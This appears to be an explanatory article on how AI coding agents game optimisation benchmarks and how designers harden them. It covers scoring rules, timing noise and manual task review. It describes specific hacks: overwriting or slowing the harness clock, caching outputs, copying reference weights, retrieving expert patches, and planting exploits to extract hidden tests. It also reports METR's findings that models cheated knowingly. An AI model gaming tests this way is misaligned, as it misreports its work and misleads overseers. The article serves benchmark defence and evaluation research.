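# Making optimisation benchmarks hard to game: shortcuts, problem review and what remains exploitable

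## What optimisation benchmarks measure and how they can be gamed

An optimisation benchmark is a set of programming tasks in which an AI agent receives a working program and tries to improve a measured quantity, usually runtime, while keeping the program correct. The agent is a language model that can read and edit files, run commands and time its own attempts. The usual score is the speedup, the runtime before the change divided by the runtime after it.

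The score is a proxy for whether the agent did engineering work that would help the program's users, which is harder to measure. Agents can often raise the score without doing that work. Researchers call this reward hacking, a term from reinforcement learning, where developers train a model by rewarding its more successful attempts and it sometimes learns to get the reward in a way they didn't intend.

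### One task and three submissions

Suppose a statistics library has a function that returns the median of a list, the middle value once the numbers are in order. The existing code sorts the whole list and picks the middle entry. This is the baseline, the unoptimised program the agent starts from. A test script builds one list of ten million numbers and calls the function on it 100 times; the list and the calls together are the workload. At one second per call (all figures here are illustrative), the baseline takes 100 seconds. A correctness test compares the returned median with the right answer. The designers also have a reference solution, a known good optimisation, usually from a human expert. The harness is the code that runs the submission, reads the clock before and after, applies the correctness test and computes the speedup. Real benchmarks have much the same parts. Each task in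 *GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025), for instance, consists of a codebase, performance tests that also check the outputs, a build script and an expert's earlier change to the same code.

One agent submits a better algorithm. Finding the middle value does not require sorting the whole list, so the new code splits the list into smaller and larger numbers, keeps only the part that must contain the middle value, and repeats. The work now grows in proportion to the length of the list, while the work of sorting grows somewhat faster. Each call takes a quarter of a second, a 4× speedup, on this list or any other of similar size.

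Another agent keeps the slow sort and adds a cache, which stores each answer with the memory address of the list that produced it. The first call takes one second and the other 99 return the stored answer almost at once, for a speedup of about 100×. The speedup roughly equals the number of calls in the test script, so 1,000 calls would give about 1,000×. The cache doesn't help a user with a new list, and if a user changes a few numbers in an old list, the function returns the outdated median because the address stays the same. The correctness test never changes the list, so the submission passes.

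A third agent leaves the function unchanged but replaces the clock the harness reads with one that runs 1,000 times too slowly, so the harness measures a tenth of a second and reports a 1,000× speedup.

| Submission | Measured time for 100 calls | Reported speedup | Speedup on a new list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100 s | 1× | 1× |
| Better algorithm | 25 s | 4× | 4× |
| Cache of past outputs | about 1 s | about 100× | 1× |
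| Slowed clock | 0.1 s | 1,000× | 1× |

The only submission of the three that helps a user with new data has the lowest score. The clock submission is plainly cheating. The cache submission is less clear-cut, because a properly built cache is sound engineering when real callers repeat their arguments, and reviewers of real submissions disagree about where such specialisation stops being legitimate.

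Definitions of cheating differ on this point. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests frontier models, counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits bugs in the evaluation environment or adopts strategies that the task disallows. On a page from late 2025, the US standards agency NIST defines cheating more broadly, as any solution that departs from what the evaluator intended, regardless of the written rules and of what the model understood or should have understood. By that definition, the cached median is a hack if the designers wanted a faster median function, even if nobody forbade caching. NIST's reason is that an unintended solution means the evaluation may not measure what its designers think it measures. Unintended solutions also make comparisons unfair, because a model that keeps to the spirit of the instructions scores below one that does not.

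### Where shortcuts lie

A shortcut is a feature of a task or harness that lets a submission score without making the intended improvement. It can come from the harness, the test inputs, a specification that omits behaviour users need, or access to a published solution.

Shortcuts in the harness arise because the agent's code and the measuring code often run in the same place. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of KernelBench, a benchmark of programs for graphics processors. The KernelBench harness reads the time through an ordinary Python function that submitted code can overwrite. If the replacement always returns zero, the elapsed time is zero and the speedup is infinite. An agent can also inflate the speedup by slowing down the original program its code is compared with. In the same paper, an agent told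 to cheat found the original program in memory and made it do useless matrix multiplications before each timed call, for a reported speedup of 93,862×. Hacks that interfere with the timer, the checks or the environment are called tampering. Because all KernelBench tasks share one harness, the same trick works on every task, but a single repair can also block it on all of them.

No such general repair exists for shortcuts that exploit the test inputs. The cached median helps only because the test script repeats one list. Similar changes help only on inputs that have a certain length or are already sorted, and Shetty and colleagues found agents inserting such input-specific fast paths. These changes overfit to the tests because they help, or are correct, only on the inputs the benchmark happens to use. To prevent this, designers have to find out how real callers use the code in each task and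 choose test inputs that vary in the same ways.

The specification is a problem because a working program's requirements are rarely all written in one document. The old median function may skip missing values, raise a clear error on an empty list and leave the caller's list in its original order, and other code may rely on all three behaviours. If the tests use only ordinary numbers and check only the returned value, an agent can make the function a few per cent faster by deleting the check for missing values. It can also avoid the time needed to copy the caller's list by reordering it in place. The legitimate algorithm in the example could do the same by accident, which is one reason a reviewer cannot always tell a hack from a bug.

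Benchmarks that take tasks from open-source projects can also be gamed because the expert's solution is already public. An agent with web access can look it up, and one with the project's full version history may find it there. NIST reports that users of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug fixes, found agents searching that history for later versions of the code. It also reports that the evaluation company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online, and that blocking Hugging Face, which hosts many of those benchmarks, lowered performance by about 15%. A copied optimisation makes the program faster on every input and breaks nothing, so neither correctness tests nor accurate timing can detect the copying. It undermines only the conclusion that the agent could have found the optimisation itself. Cutting off access does not fully solve the problem, because the model may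 have seen the solution during training.

### Why an open-ended score invites gaming

In a benchmark with a pass mark, an agent whose bug fix works already has full credit, so a hack would add nothing. A speedup score has no such limit, and Shetty and colleagues describe performance gains as inherently unbounded because an unexplored bottleneck may always remain. The agent with the honest 4× on the median task can therefore still gain by adding the cache. The first call then takes a quarter of a second, the rest take almost no time, and the score rises from 4× to about 400×. Hacks raise the scores of capable agents as well as weak ones, usually by more than honest work does. Designers also can't simply reject every score above the maximum possible speedup, because nobody knows the lowest possible runtime for a large codebase.

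A benchmark can turn the speedup into a pass mark. GSO, for example, counts a task as solved if the agent's version is correct and reaches 95% of the speed of the expert's. This removes the reward for exaggerating a speedup beyond the mark, but an agent that falls short still has a reason to cheat, and the cached median would easily pass against a 4× reference solution. Agents also searched through version history in SWE-bench Verified, even though a fix there either passes or fails. The argument against open-ended scores is about incentives and does not by itself show how much more often agents cheat under them.

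An open scale has one advantage for reviewers, which is that a hacked speedup is sometimes too large to believe, whereas a hacked pass looks the same as an honest one. Simple physical limits can show when a speedup is impossible. To find a median, a program must read every number at least once. Ten million eight-byte numbers occupy 80 megabytes, so 100 calls must read 8 gigabytes, which takes 0.4 seconds on a machine that reads 20 gigabytes per second from memory. Any speedup above 250× therefore means that the program did not read the list on each call or that the clock was wrong. This limit exposes the slowed clock, at 1,000×, but it misses the cache, at 100×, and cannot catch the deleted check for missing values.

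A large speedup does not prove that a model used a hack. Replacing a badly chosen algorithm can legitimately make a program hundreds of times faster on long inputs. Shetty and colleagues treat a result well ahead of the expert's as a sign that the model did more than recall the expert's solution from training. That inference is reasonable only once someone has ruled out the other shortcuts, because caching results or tampering with the clock can also produce a better time than the expert's.

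### METR's findings on RE-Bench

Researchers had long known that AI systems exploit loopholes in the tasks people set them, and in June 2025 METR reported that frontier models were gaming its own tests, including RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks in AI development. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), simple monitoring of the models' chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts, was enough to detect and catalogue the hacks. NIST quotes METR's researchers as saying that the models modified tests or scoring code, obtained the implementation or answer that the harness used to check their work, and exploited other loopholes, often successfully. METR concluded that the models were aware that this behaviour went against users' intentions and cheated anyway.

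Zhong and colleagues, citing METR, report that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, reward-hacked in 30.4% of RE-Bench runs. The figure is second-hand, and METR's progress report gives no rate to check it against. The rate also varies widely between tasks. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, the write-up of a one-week course project, puts METR's rate on one optimisation task at almost 100%.

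In that task the agent has to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model, which means training an existing model further on new data. The score is the logarithm of the script's runtime in seconds, and lower is better. A submission is valid only if the weights it produces, the numbers that make up the trained model, stay close to those of a reference model, with absolute differences that add up to less than 5.3. The shortcut is to copy the reference weights into the output folder and skip the training. An exact copy has a difference of zero, so it passes the check, and the runtime shrinks to the time needed to copy files. Because the score is logarithmic, it has no lower limit, and every halving of the runtime improves it by the same amount. Cutting the runtime to one hundredth therefore improves the score by more than six halvings would, which few honest optimisations of a training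 script could match. The hack exploits two of the locations described above, because the agent could access the answer and the check examined the weights without establishing that any training had taken place.

The course project ran o3 ten times on a later version of the task, and a language model judge classed all ten attempts as hacks. Adding a sentence that forbade copying the reference model made no difference, nor did longer and clearer instructions. A warning that cheating would lead to disqualification cut the hacks to three runs in ten. When the project rephrased the task as a casual request from a colleague, the hacking returned. The drop from ten to three is hard to attribute to chance, but the project ran only ten attempts per condition, used the most hackable task in the set, and had tested the judge on only a handful of examples, which it passed. Still, the results cast doubt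 on the idea that o3 hacked because the instructions were unclear.

In its November 2025 report on OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used an automated monitor to screen 385 runs on RE-Bench and on HCAST, a broader suite of software tasks. The monitor flagged 27 runs, and human reviewers confirmed 14 of them as reward hacks, or about 4% of all runs. This rate is not directly comparable with o3's 30.4%, because the 385 runs include many tasks outside RE-Bench and METR disqualified only unambiguous hacks that had made an attempt look successful. The monitor had caught 95% of earlier hacks by other models, so it probably detects familiar tricks well, but how well it detects new ones is largely unknown.

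METR's headline measure is the time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, measured by how long a human would need. Scoring those 14 hacked runs as failures lowered the estimate from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes.

By June 2026 METR had detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run on the same agent set-up. In one task the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests, and in another it recovered concealed source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours when it scored cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them (with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours), and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. It regards none of the three as a robust measurement.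 The handling of cheating thus changed the estimate by a factor of more than 20, compared with about 1.4 in November 2025. Most of these tasks reward completing a piece of work rather than making a program faster, so the figures are only indirectly relevant to optimisation benchmarks. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), also reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

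Different kinds of evidence support different conclusions about gaming. Analysis of a scoring rule can prove that a shortcut exists, as the arithmetic of the cached median does, without showing that any agent takes it. Designers' review records document the shortcuts people found and the work of removing them, but not the shortcuts they missed. A case report shows that a particular hack happened at least once. Measuring how often hacks happen requires inspecting a whole body of submissions, and the rate depends on what the inspectors count as a hack and what they notice. Experiments that vary one condition, such as the agent's access to the tests, can show whether that condition changes the hack rate for the models and tasks tested. Deliberate attacks, in which people instruct an agent to cheat, show what is possible, but agents without such instructions may cheat far less.

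## Scoring rules and timing noise: what the arithmetic rewards

A benchmark's harness times the baseline and the agent's version on each test in a task. The benchmark averages the resulting speedups into one score for the task, then averages the task scores into one score for the agent. The type of average determines how much one extreme speedup can raise the agent's score, and so how much the agent can gain from a hack that works on a single test or task.

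### Three ways to average speedups

Shetty and colleagues compare ways of averaging speedups on a task with two tests. An agent's patch (its edits to the code) makes one test ten times slower, a speedup of 0.1, and the other 1,000 times faster. The arithmetic mean, the sum of the speedups divided by their number, is about 500. The geometric mean, here the square root of their product, is 10. The harmonic mean, the number of speedups divided by the sum of their reciprocals, is 2/(10 + 0.001), or about 0.2. The patch looks like a large improvement by the arithmetic and geometric means, but like a fivefold slowdown by the harmonic mean.

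The harmonic mean of the speedups corresponds to the total time a user would wait. If the baseline takes one second on each of two tests, and the patched program takes ten seconds on one and a thousandth of a second on the other, the total rises from two seconds to 10.001, a speedup of about 0.2. Even an infinite speedup on the fast test would leave the total at ten seconds.

The averages also differ when a hack doesn't slow the other tests. Suppose a patch makes one of a task's ten tests 1,000 times faster and leaves the other nine at baseline speed.

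| Average | Speedups of 0.1 and 1,000 | Nine tests at 1×, one at 1,000× |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | about 500 | 100.9 |
| Geometric mean | 10 | 2.0 |
| Harmonic mean | about 0.2 | 1.11 |

Shetty and colleagues also considered a geometric mean with a penalty for variation between tests, exp(μ − γσ²/2), where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the log speedups and γ sets the strength of the penalty. They rejected it because it penalises large gains as well as slowdowns. With γ = 1 and two tests, a patch that doubles the speed of both scores 2, but a patch that speeds up one test 2× and the other 1,000× scores about 0.36, even though it is at least as fast on both.

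The harmonic mean can still hide a slowdown. In *Accelerate Bench*, a benchmark of 32 scientific computing tasks that run on ordinary processors, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of speedups of 0.75 and 1,000, whose harmonic mean is about 1.5. They also looked for hidden slowdowns in the 421 correct submissions for which they had separate timings for each input. Of the 175 that reached an overall speedup of 1.25×, eight were slower on at least one input, and every repeated timing confirmed the slowdown for only one of the eight. None of the 107 that reached 2× was slower on any input. The weakness thus had little effect in practice there, but ruling it out requires a separate limit for each test, with some allowance for timing error.

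An average can also weight tests by their length. Accelerate Bench usually divides a task's total baseline runtime by its total new runtime, which is a harmonic mean that gives more weight to inputs with longer baseline runtimes. If the baseline takes 90 seconds on one input and 10 seconds on another, a hack that reduces the 90-second run to zero gives a speedup of 10×, compared with 2× under a harmonic mean with equal weights. Total runtime is the better measure for a user who runs the inputs in those proportions, but it also makes the longest input by far the most valuable to fake.

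### How many tests a hack must cover in GSO

GSO compares the agent with a human expert by dividing the expert's runtime by the agent's runtime on each test, then taking the harmonic mean, S, of these ratios over all tests in the task. The measure Opt_p counts a task as solved if the patch passes the correctness checks and S is at least p. The default p is 0.95, which is the pass mark mentioned earlier. With p = 0, any correct patch would count.

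This definition makes it possible to work out how many tests a hack must cover. Suppose a task has n tests and the expert's version is h times faster than the baseline on each of them. A hack makes k tests run in almost no time and leaves the rest at baseline speed. On each remaining test the agent takes h times as long as the expert, so that test adds h to the sum of reciprocals. The faked tests add almost nothing. The score therefore tends to

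S = n / ((n − k)h).

With ten tests and an expert speedup of 2×, faking four tests gives 10/(6 × 2), or 0.83, and the patch fails. Faking five gives 10/(5 × 2), or 1.0, and the patch passes.

The number of tests a hack has to fake rises with the expert's speedup. If the expert is only 1.2× faster than the baseline, faking two tests out of ten is enough. *PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a median expert speedup of 2.43× in GSO, at which a hack has to fake six of ten tests. At 10× it has to fake nine.

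Under the arithmetic or geometric mean, one faked test would be enough to pass. With ten tests and an expert patch twice as fast as the baseline, a patch that left nine tests at baseline speed would pass on the arithmetic mean by running the tenth five times as fast as the expert. On the geometric mean it would have to run that test about 307 times as fast, which a cache can easily do if the test repeats its calls often enough. On the harmonic mean, no speed on one test would be enough.

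These figures assume that the agent does no honest work. If it has honestly reached a 1.5× speedup on every test, against the expert's 2×, faking two of the ten tests raises S to 0.94, just below the threshold, and faking three raises it to 1.07. An agent that is already close to the expert therefore has to fake fewer tests to pass.

The calculation also assumes that the shortcut works only on particular tests, as a fast path for arrays of one shape does. Slowing the clock works on every test, and so does caching if all the tests repeat their calls. In those cases k equals n, and the patch passes however good the expert was. The harmonic mean therefore protects against overfitting to some of the tests, but not against a hack that covers them all.

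GSO also reports Opt@K, the share of tasks that an agent solves in at least one of K attempts. Occasional hacks raise this score more than they raise a single-attempt score. If each attempt independently had a 4% chance of passing by a hack (an illustrative figure), at least one of ten attempts would pass that way about a third of the time.

### A bounded reward

Accelerate Bench has no expert target. A correct program earns

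1 − T/B,

where T is its runtime and B is the baseline runtime, and an incorrect or slower program earns zero. The reward is the fraction of the baseline runtime that the agent saved. A speedup of 2× earns 0.5, 10× earns 0.9 and 1,000× earns 0.999. The main score is the average reward over the 32 tasks.

Suppose a hack raises an agent's speedup on one of 12 tasks from 10× to 1,000×. The geometric mean of the speedups is multiplied by the twelfth root of 100, so it rises by about 47%. The mean reward rises by (0.999 − 0.9)/12, or about 0.008.

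Liu and colleagues show that if every failed or slower program counts as a speedup of 1×, the harmonic mean of the speedups over all tasks equals 1/(1 − mean reward), so the harmonic mean ranks agents identically to this reward. With a logarithmic score, by contrast, each doubling of the speedup adds the same amount. In their data from an earlier version of the benchmark, two tasks with very large speedups supplied 22% of all points under the bounded reward and 38% under the logarithm. Switching to the logarithm also changed which agent came first.

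The bound limits what an agent can gain from extreme speedups, but a hack that makes an unimproved program appear twice as fast still gets half of the available reward. In the median example, the honest algorithm scores 0.75 at 4× and the cache scores 0.99 at about 100×. The cache still scores higher, but by a much smaller margin than on raw speedup.

Bounding the reward may also make hacks harder to spot. An agent that fakes a believable 10× speedup scores only 0.099 less than one that fakes 1,000×, so it has little reason to report a speedup that would alarm a reviewer. Reviewers therefore need to see the raw speedups even when the score barely depends on them.

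Because the reward never falls below zero, timing noise can only raise an unmodified program's score. Liu and colleagues tested this by submitting the unmodified programs for all 32 tasks. Their speedups ranged from 0.923× to 1.017×, and together they scored 0.40%, compared with 25.5% to 67.4% for the 16 agents. Small rewards depend heavily on the exact baseline. When the researchers increased the baseline times in an earlier set of results by 1%, 50 correct submissions that had earned nothing received some credit. However, removing credit for every saving below 1% in the first version's main results changed no agent's score by more than 0.09 percentage points.

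### Reference solutions that stop being faster

Timing noise causes more trouble when the improvement a benchmark requires is small. In July 2026, Chen, Sun and colleagues tested this on GSO and two other benchmarks built from real open-source projects, in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* *SWE-Perf* (2025) has 140 tasks and times the projects' existing unit tests, which are small correctness checks. *SWE-fficiency* (2025) has 498 tasks from nine widely used Python libraries. Each task comes with an expert's patch, correctness tests that cover the code the expert changed, and a script that runs a performance workload.

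Chen and colleagues ran the reference solution for each of the 740 tasks three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine, for 12 replays per task. The machines all had 64 virtual processors and 256 gigabytes of memory, but their Intel and AMD chips came from different generations, which Google had introduced between 2019 and 2025. The researchers then checked whether each solution still beat the baseline and still met the rule that the benchmark's designers had used to admit the task.

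The benchmarks have different rules for admitting tasks. GSO requires a speedup of at least 1.2× on each selected test, or 1.1× for some tasks with few tests. SWE-Perf times each test 20 times, discards outliers and requires a gain of more than 5% that a statistical test supports. SWE-fficiency requires the average time saved to exceed twice the standard deviation of the optimised program's runtime.

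| | GSO | SWE-Perf | SWE-fficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 102 | 140 | 498 |
| Usable result in all 12 replays | 98 | 138 | 498 |
| Reference faster than baseline in all 12 | 91 | 48 | 470 |
| Reference met the admission rule in all 12 | 39 | 11 | 411 |
| Median change in runtime | −54.20% | −0.03% | −56.04% |
| Median standard deviation across replays (percentage points) | 3.81 | 1.41 | 2.41 |

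SWE-Perf's timings varied less between replays than those of the other two benchmarks, but the changes it measures are mostly small. The median reference solution changed the runtime by only 0.03%, and 101 of the 138 usable tasks lay within five percentage points of no change, so a small shift in timing can turn a gain into a loss. Chen and colleagues think the likely cause is the use of existing unit tests, together with the low 5% threshold. Programmers write unit tests to check correctness, so little of the tests' runtime may be in the code that the expert made faster. The comparison is somewhat harsh on SWE-Perf, because its figure includes only the part of a gain that the repeated timings support statistically. Even so, 90 of its usable reference solutions failed to beat the baseline in at least one replay.

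GSO's fall from 91 tasks to 39 probably has a different explanation. Its rule applies to each test separately, so a reference solution that halves the total runtime can still fail because one test fell to 1.19× in one of the 12 replays. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that requiring success in every replay may exclude usable tasks. The 39 are best read as the tasks whose targets are stable on all four machines, and the other 63 are not necessarily broken.

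When the reference is unstable, a patch can earn credit without improving anything. At p = 0.95, an unchanged program passes GSO's speed test whenever the expert's measured speedup is below 1/0.95, or about 1.05×. GSO admitted only tasks with larger gains, but in seven of the usable tasks the expert's version failed to beat the baseline in at least one replay, and an empty patch would have matched it in those replays. SWE-Perf measures an agent's gain over the original program, so an empty patch should earn nothing. *SWE-Perf* concludes that models fall well short of expert-level optimisation, but this comparison is hard to interpret because on many tasks the expert's own gain is too small to reproduce reliably.

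Shetty and colleagues had reported that GSO's results do not depend on the machine. They timed agents' patches on machines with 16, 32 and 64 cores and found that the raw speedups differed but Opt@K stayed the same, because they always timed the agent and the expert on the same machine. The audit does not directly contradict this, because it tested whether the expert's gain holds on a different processor, not whether agents' passes turned into failures.

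Noise can also grow as a program gets faster, because a short run leaves less time for disturbances to average out. When Liu and colleagues repeatedly timed one heavily optimised solver for linear equations on the same input, its runtimes typically varied by 34% of their mean, compared with 3.5% for the baseline. Noise estimates based on the slow original program would have missed this. The noise was smaller across the whole benchmark. When they rescored the same submissions from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, its overall score had a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, and across new attempts by the same agent the standard deviation was about 2.5 points. A hack that adds a point or two to an agent's average would therefore be indistinguishable from noise in the score, and reviewers would have to find it in the individual submissions.

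### When a few bad tasks decide the ranking

SWE-fficiency divides the agent's speedup on each task by the expert's. An agent that reaches 5× where the expert reached 10× gets a ratio of 0.5. A failed patch counts as no change, so its ratio is one divided by the expert's speedup. The final score is the harmonic mean of the ratios, with any ratio below 0.001 set to 0.001.

The harmonic mean divides the number of tasks by the sum of the reciprocals of their ratios, so a larger sum means a lower score. A task on which the agent matches the expert adds 1 to the sum. Beating the expert can reduce that by at most 1, because even an infinitely fast program would add 0. A task at the minimum ratio adds 1,000. An agent that matched the expert on 497 of 498 tasks and fell to the minimum on the other would score 498/(497 + 1,000), or 0.33.

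Something close to this happens on the public leaderboard. Chen and colleagues examined the eight submissions that appear on both the GSO and SWE-fficiency leaderboards and found that the ten worst of the 498 tasks accounted for 58.5% to 82.8% of the denominator. In the submission that used Claude Opus 4.5, a single task with a ratio of 0.00134 accounted for 33.6%.

That task shows that the harmonic mean removes almost all the benefit of extreme gains but makes modest gains on the worst tasks extremely valuable. The submission's official score was 0.225, which implies a denominator of about 2,213. If a hack made some other task, on which the agent already matched the expert, infinitely fast, the score would rise to 0.2251. If a hack made the worst task just ten times faster, still barely over 1% of the expert's speed, the score would rise to about 0.32.

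An agent works on one task at a time and would not normally take this arithmetic into account. But a single undetected hack can reorder the leaderboard, and developers who use this score to choose between versions of an agent will favour the version that hacked a task where the hack raises the score most.

This leverage comes from combining the harmonic mean with a comparison to the expert. Accelerate Bench's reward also corresponds to a harmonic mean, but it compares programs with the baseline, so a failure counts as 1× and lowers the score by at most one task's share. Liu and colleagues tested comparing each agent instead with the best speedup any agent had achieved on the task. On one task the best was 89×, and Kimi K3, which had earned nothing there, fell from second-last place to last, behind an agent with about half its score under the normal rule.

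Chen and colleagues examined how much the scoring rule affects the order of the eight submissions that appear on both the GSO and SWE-fficiency leaderboards. The two official leaderboards order nine of the 28 pairs differently. Applying GSO's pass mark to the SWE-fficiency results reduced that number to six, so the tasks themselves must also contribute to the disagreement. The researchers then kept SWE-fficiency's harmonic mean but raised the minimum ratio from 0.001 to 0.5, so that no task could add more than two units to the sum of reciprocals.

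| Model in the submission | GSO rank | SWE-fficiency rank | SWE-fficiency rank with minimum ratio 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-5 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Six of the eight ranks changed, and the new order disagrees with GSO's on only three pairs. With so few submissions, the agreement could partly be luck, and Chen and colleagues do not recommend 0.5 as the right value. A minimum of 0.5 also gives a broken patch the same score as a correct one that reaches half the expert's speed, because every ratio below 0.5 counts the same. An agent that is far behind the expert then has less to lose from a risky change. Under GSO's pass mark, even a correct patch at 90% of the expert's speed scores the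 same as a broken one.

The choice of average also affects conclusions about how good agents are. *SWE-fficiency* reported in 2025 that agents remained well below expert performance. The later submission with Claude Opus 4.6 beats the expert on 258 of the 498 tasks and has a median ratio of 1.006, but its score is 0.155, which a reader could easily take to mean about 16% of the expert's speed.

The remaining gap is smaller still when the best submission for each task is counted. Chen and colleagues took the 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks whose references had stayed valid and collected ten public submissions for each. At least one submission matched or beat the reference on 384 tasks, and at least one beat the baseline on 449. On the 66 tasks without a match, the best patch typically reached 85% to 88% of the reference's speedup. No single agent matched the reference on all 384 tasks. The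 figure is also an upper limit on what honest work had achieved, because a hack that passed the tests would count as a match. If the figure is roughly right, these references will soon stop separating strong agents. Designers could then set harder targets or return to open-ended speedups, where hacks can raise scores more.

### Repeated timing and caching

The usual remedy for noise is to run the workload many times and average the results. In the median example, repetition also allowed the cache to improve the score. Reporting the median of the repeated timings, which is less sensitive to outliers, would increase the cache's advantage. If one run in 100 takes a second and the rest take almost no time, the mean is about a hundredth of a second but the median is close to zero.

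Deng and colleagues observed the effect on SWE-fficiency-Lite, a random sample of 100 SWE-fficiency tasks. SWE-fficiency starts a new process for each evaluation, so a program cannot keep results between evaluations, but the benchmark times the workload repeatedly within each process. The researchers gave an agent using GPT-5.1 several attempts per task and told it after each attempt how fast its patch was. The agent solved 62% of the tasks by GSO's 95% criterion. A hack detector, which combined a language model judge with a check for code that behaves differently while being timed, flagged 18 of the successful patches, leaving 44% of the tasks solved. Fourteen of the 18 kept results or other state between runs.

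They then changed the test script to time only the first run and repeated the experiment. The agent solved 49% of the tasks, and the detector flagged three patches, leaving 46%. The reported score fell by 13 percentage points, while the score without hacks barely changed. This was one repetition with one model, and the detector may have missed hacks in both versions. But the drop from 18 flagged patches to three is large, and the mechanism is clear, because the agent had been optimising the number it received and a cache no longer improved it.

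Timing a single run means that noise can't be averaged out. Deng and colleagues found that this added variation averaging less than 3% of the runtime. That is acceptable on SWE-fficiency-Lite, where the median expert speedup is 3.57×, but it would obscure most of the gains in SWE-Perf. Benchmarks with large expected speedups can therefore time a single run, which gives caches no advantage, but those with tiny speedups need repeated runs. Another option is to run each repetition in a new process or with new inputs, so that the code has to do the work again every time.

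### Shortcuts that no scoring rule can remove

A scoring rule uses only the measured runtimes and correctness results, so a hack and an honest optimisation that match on both get the same score under any rule. In the median example, a clock that runs at a quarter of the correct speed produces a 4× speedup on every test, as the better algorithm does. The choice of average can limit how much a faked speedup raises the score, but it cannot show whether the speedup is real.

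The same applies to an agent that finds and submits the expert's own patch. Its ratio is 1 on every test, apart from noise, and it passes GSO's speed criterion by definition. It also gets full credit for matching the expert on SWE-fficiency, and under a bounded reward it gets credit for whatever the patch saves.

A scoring rule also cannot detect a broken requirement that the tests don't cover, such as the median function's handling of missing values. Tests for numerical programs usually accept small errors, so an agent can gain speed by giving up accuracy within the tolerance. Liu and colleagues judged 173 submissions twice more with the same checks, and seven produced output that was within the tolerance once and outside it the other time. They do not suggest that the agents aimed for the limit, and many of their tasks use new inputs at each judgement, but programs this close to the limit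 can pass or fail by chance.

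## Designers' records of reviewing problems by hand

No scoring rule can remove every shortcut, so designers also have to look for shortcuts in the tasks themselves. An appendix to the GSO paper describes shortcuts the benchmark's designers found before release and what they did about them.

### From commit histories to 102 tasks

GSO's tasks come from speedups that experts had already made. Open-source projects keep a public history of commits, the individual changes that programmers make to the code. Shetty and colleagues built a four-step pipeline that finds commits that made a program faster and turns them into tasks:

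1. A language model, helped by simple rules about code changes, picks out commits that appear to concern performance.
2. For each commit, the pipeline identifies the public functions that run the changed code. An expert may have edited a C routine deep inside NumPy, a Python library for numerical computing, that users reach only through a Python function.
3. A language model writes performance tests for each pair of function and commit.
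4. The pipeline runs the tests on the code before and after the commit. It keeps the commit if the outputs match and several tests show a significant speedup.

The model wrote better tests when its prompt included the files affected by the commit and the related discussion. With this information, 43.3% of commits passed the last step, compared with 32.5% without it.

These steps show that the expert's version is faster and that the tests can measure the difference, but not that an agent has to do comparable work to get the same result. Shetty and colleagues left that question to a manual review, in which they removed candidates with weak tests or results they could not reproduce. They also selected for variety and difficulty, using the number of lines, files and functions the expert had changed, the programming languages involved and the size of the speedup. They ended up with 102 tasks from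 10 codebases, including 70 tasks from NumPy and the data analysis library pandas.

### What trial runs with models exposed

As part of this review, Shetty and colleagues gave some early candidates to a few language models and looked at how the models might cheat.

On some tasks, adding one line of Python that caches a function's past outputs matched the expert's speedup and earned as much credit. The median expert patch in GSO is 108 lines long. The paper does not give a separate fix for this problem. Designers can vary the workload until the cache stops helping. If real callers repeat their arguments, however, the task is easier than it looked, which is a reason to drop it from a benchmark meant to be hard.

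Other tests called a function repeatedly with the same arguments to get reliable timings, and the models cached the output. Shetty and colleagues removed the repetition from the test scripts and ran each script several times instead, so results cached in memory during one run were not available in the next. SWE-fficiency, which came out later, kept the repetition inside one process and had the caching problem that Deng and colleagues measured.

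The trials also showed that some tests missed edge cases or covered only a small part of the possible inputs. Shetty and colleagues generated additional tests with more varied inputs and discarded some problems. The broader tests helped in their later evaluation, where the test suite rejected a patch by OpenAI's o4-mini. The patch sped up a NumPy function that pads strings to a given width, but only for input arrays whose shapes matched.

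The paper concludes that GSO's specifications and tests "currently detect such issues" and that monitoring remains critical. The rejected patch supports the claim about detection, but the trials are weak evidence. They covered only some early candidates, and the paper does not name the models, count the shortcuts or report whether anyone repeated the trials after the repairs. On the project's website, Shetty and colleagues describe the candidate tasks as manually validated for resistance to reward hacking, which is more than the appendix documents.

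### Reviewing one published test

The appendix also prints one complete test, for NumPy's string replacement function, which readers can review in the same way. The test downloads *Pride and Prejudice* from Project Gutenberg, splits it into lines and adds 1,000 strings of random characters. It shuffles the strings, then changes every " the " to capitals, followed by the first two occurrences of "and" in each string, and then " of ". It times only these replacements. The test saves the shape of the resulting array and its first five entries, and compares them with the saved result of a reference run.

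The test checks only the first five strings, and the novel has more than 10,000 lines, so it covers fewer than one string in 2,000. A reviewer should question this, although Shetty and colleagues write that the test has "robust validation mechanisms". A replacement function that processes those five strings and returns the others unchanged would pass the check in almost no time. GSO gives the agent a performance test as its specification, so an agent can find a check like this as easily as a reviewer can.

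The inputs have weaknesses too. The test uses a fixed random seed, so the same five strings always come first unless the downloaded text changes. If none of the five contains any of the three patterns, even a function that does nothing passes. The random strings add little, because each character has only a 1.4% chance of being a particular letter. All 1,000 of them together should contain "and" about 0.3 times on average, so they mostly test what happens when there is nothing to replace. Only a string with at least three occurrences of "and" can test whether the function stops after two replacements, and few lines of a novel have that many.

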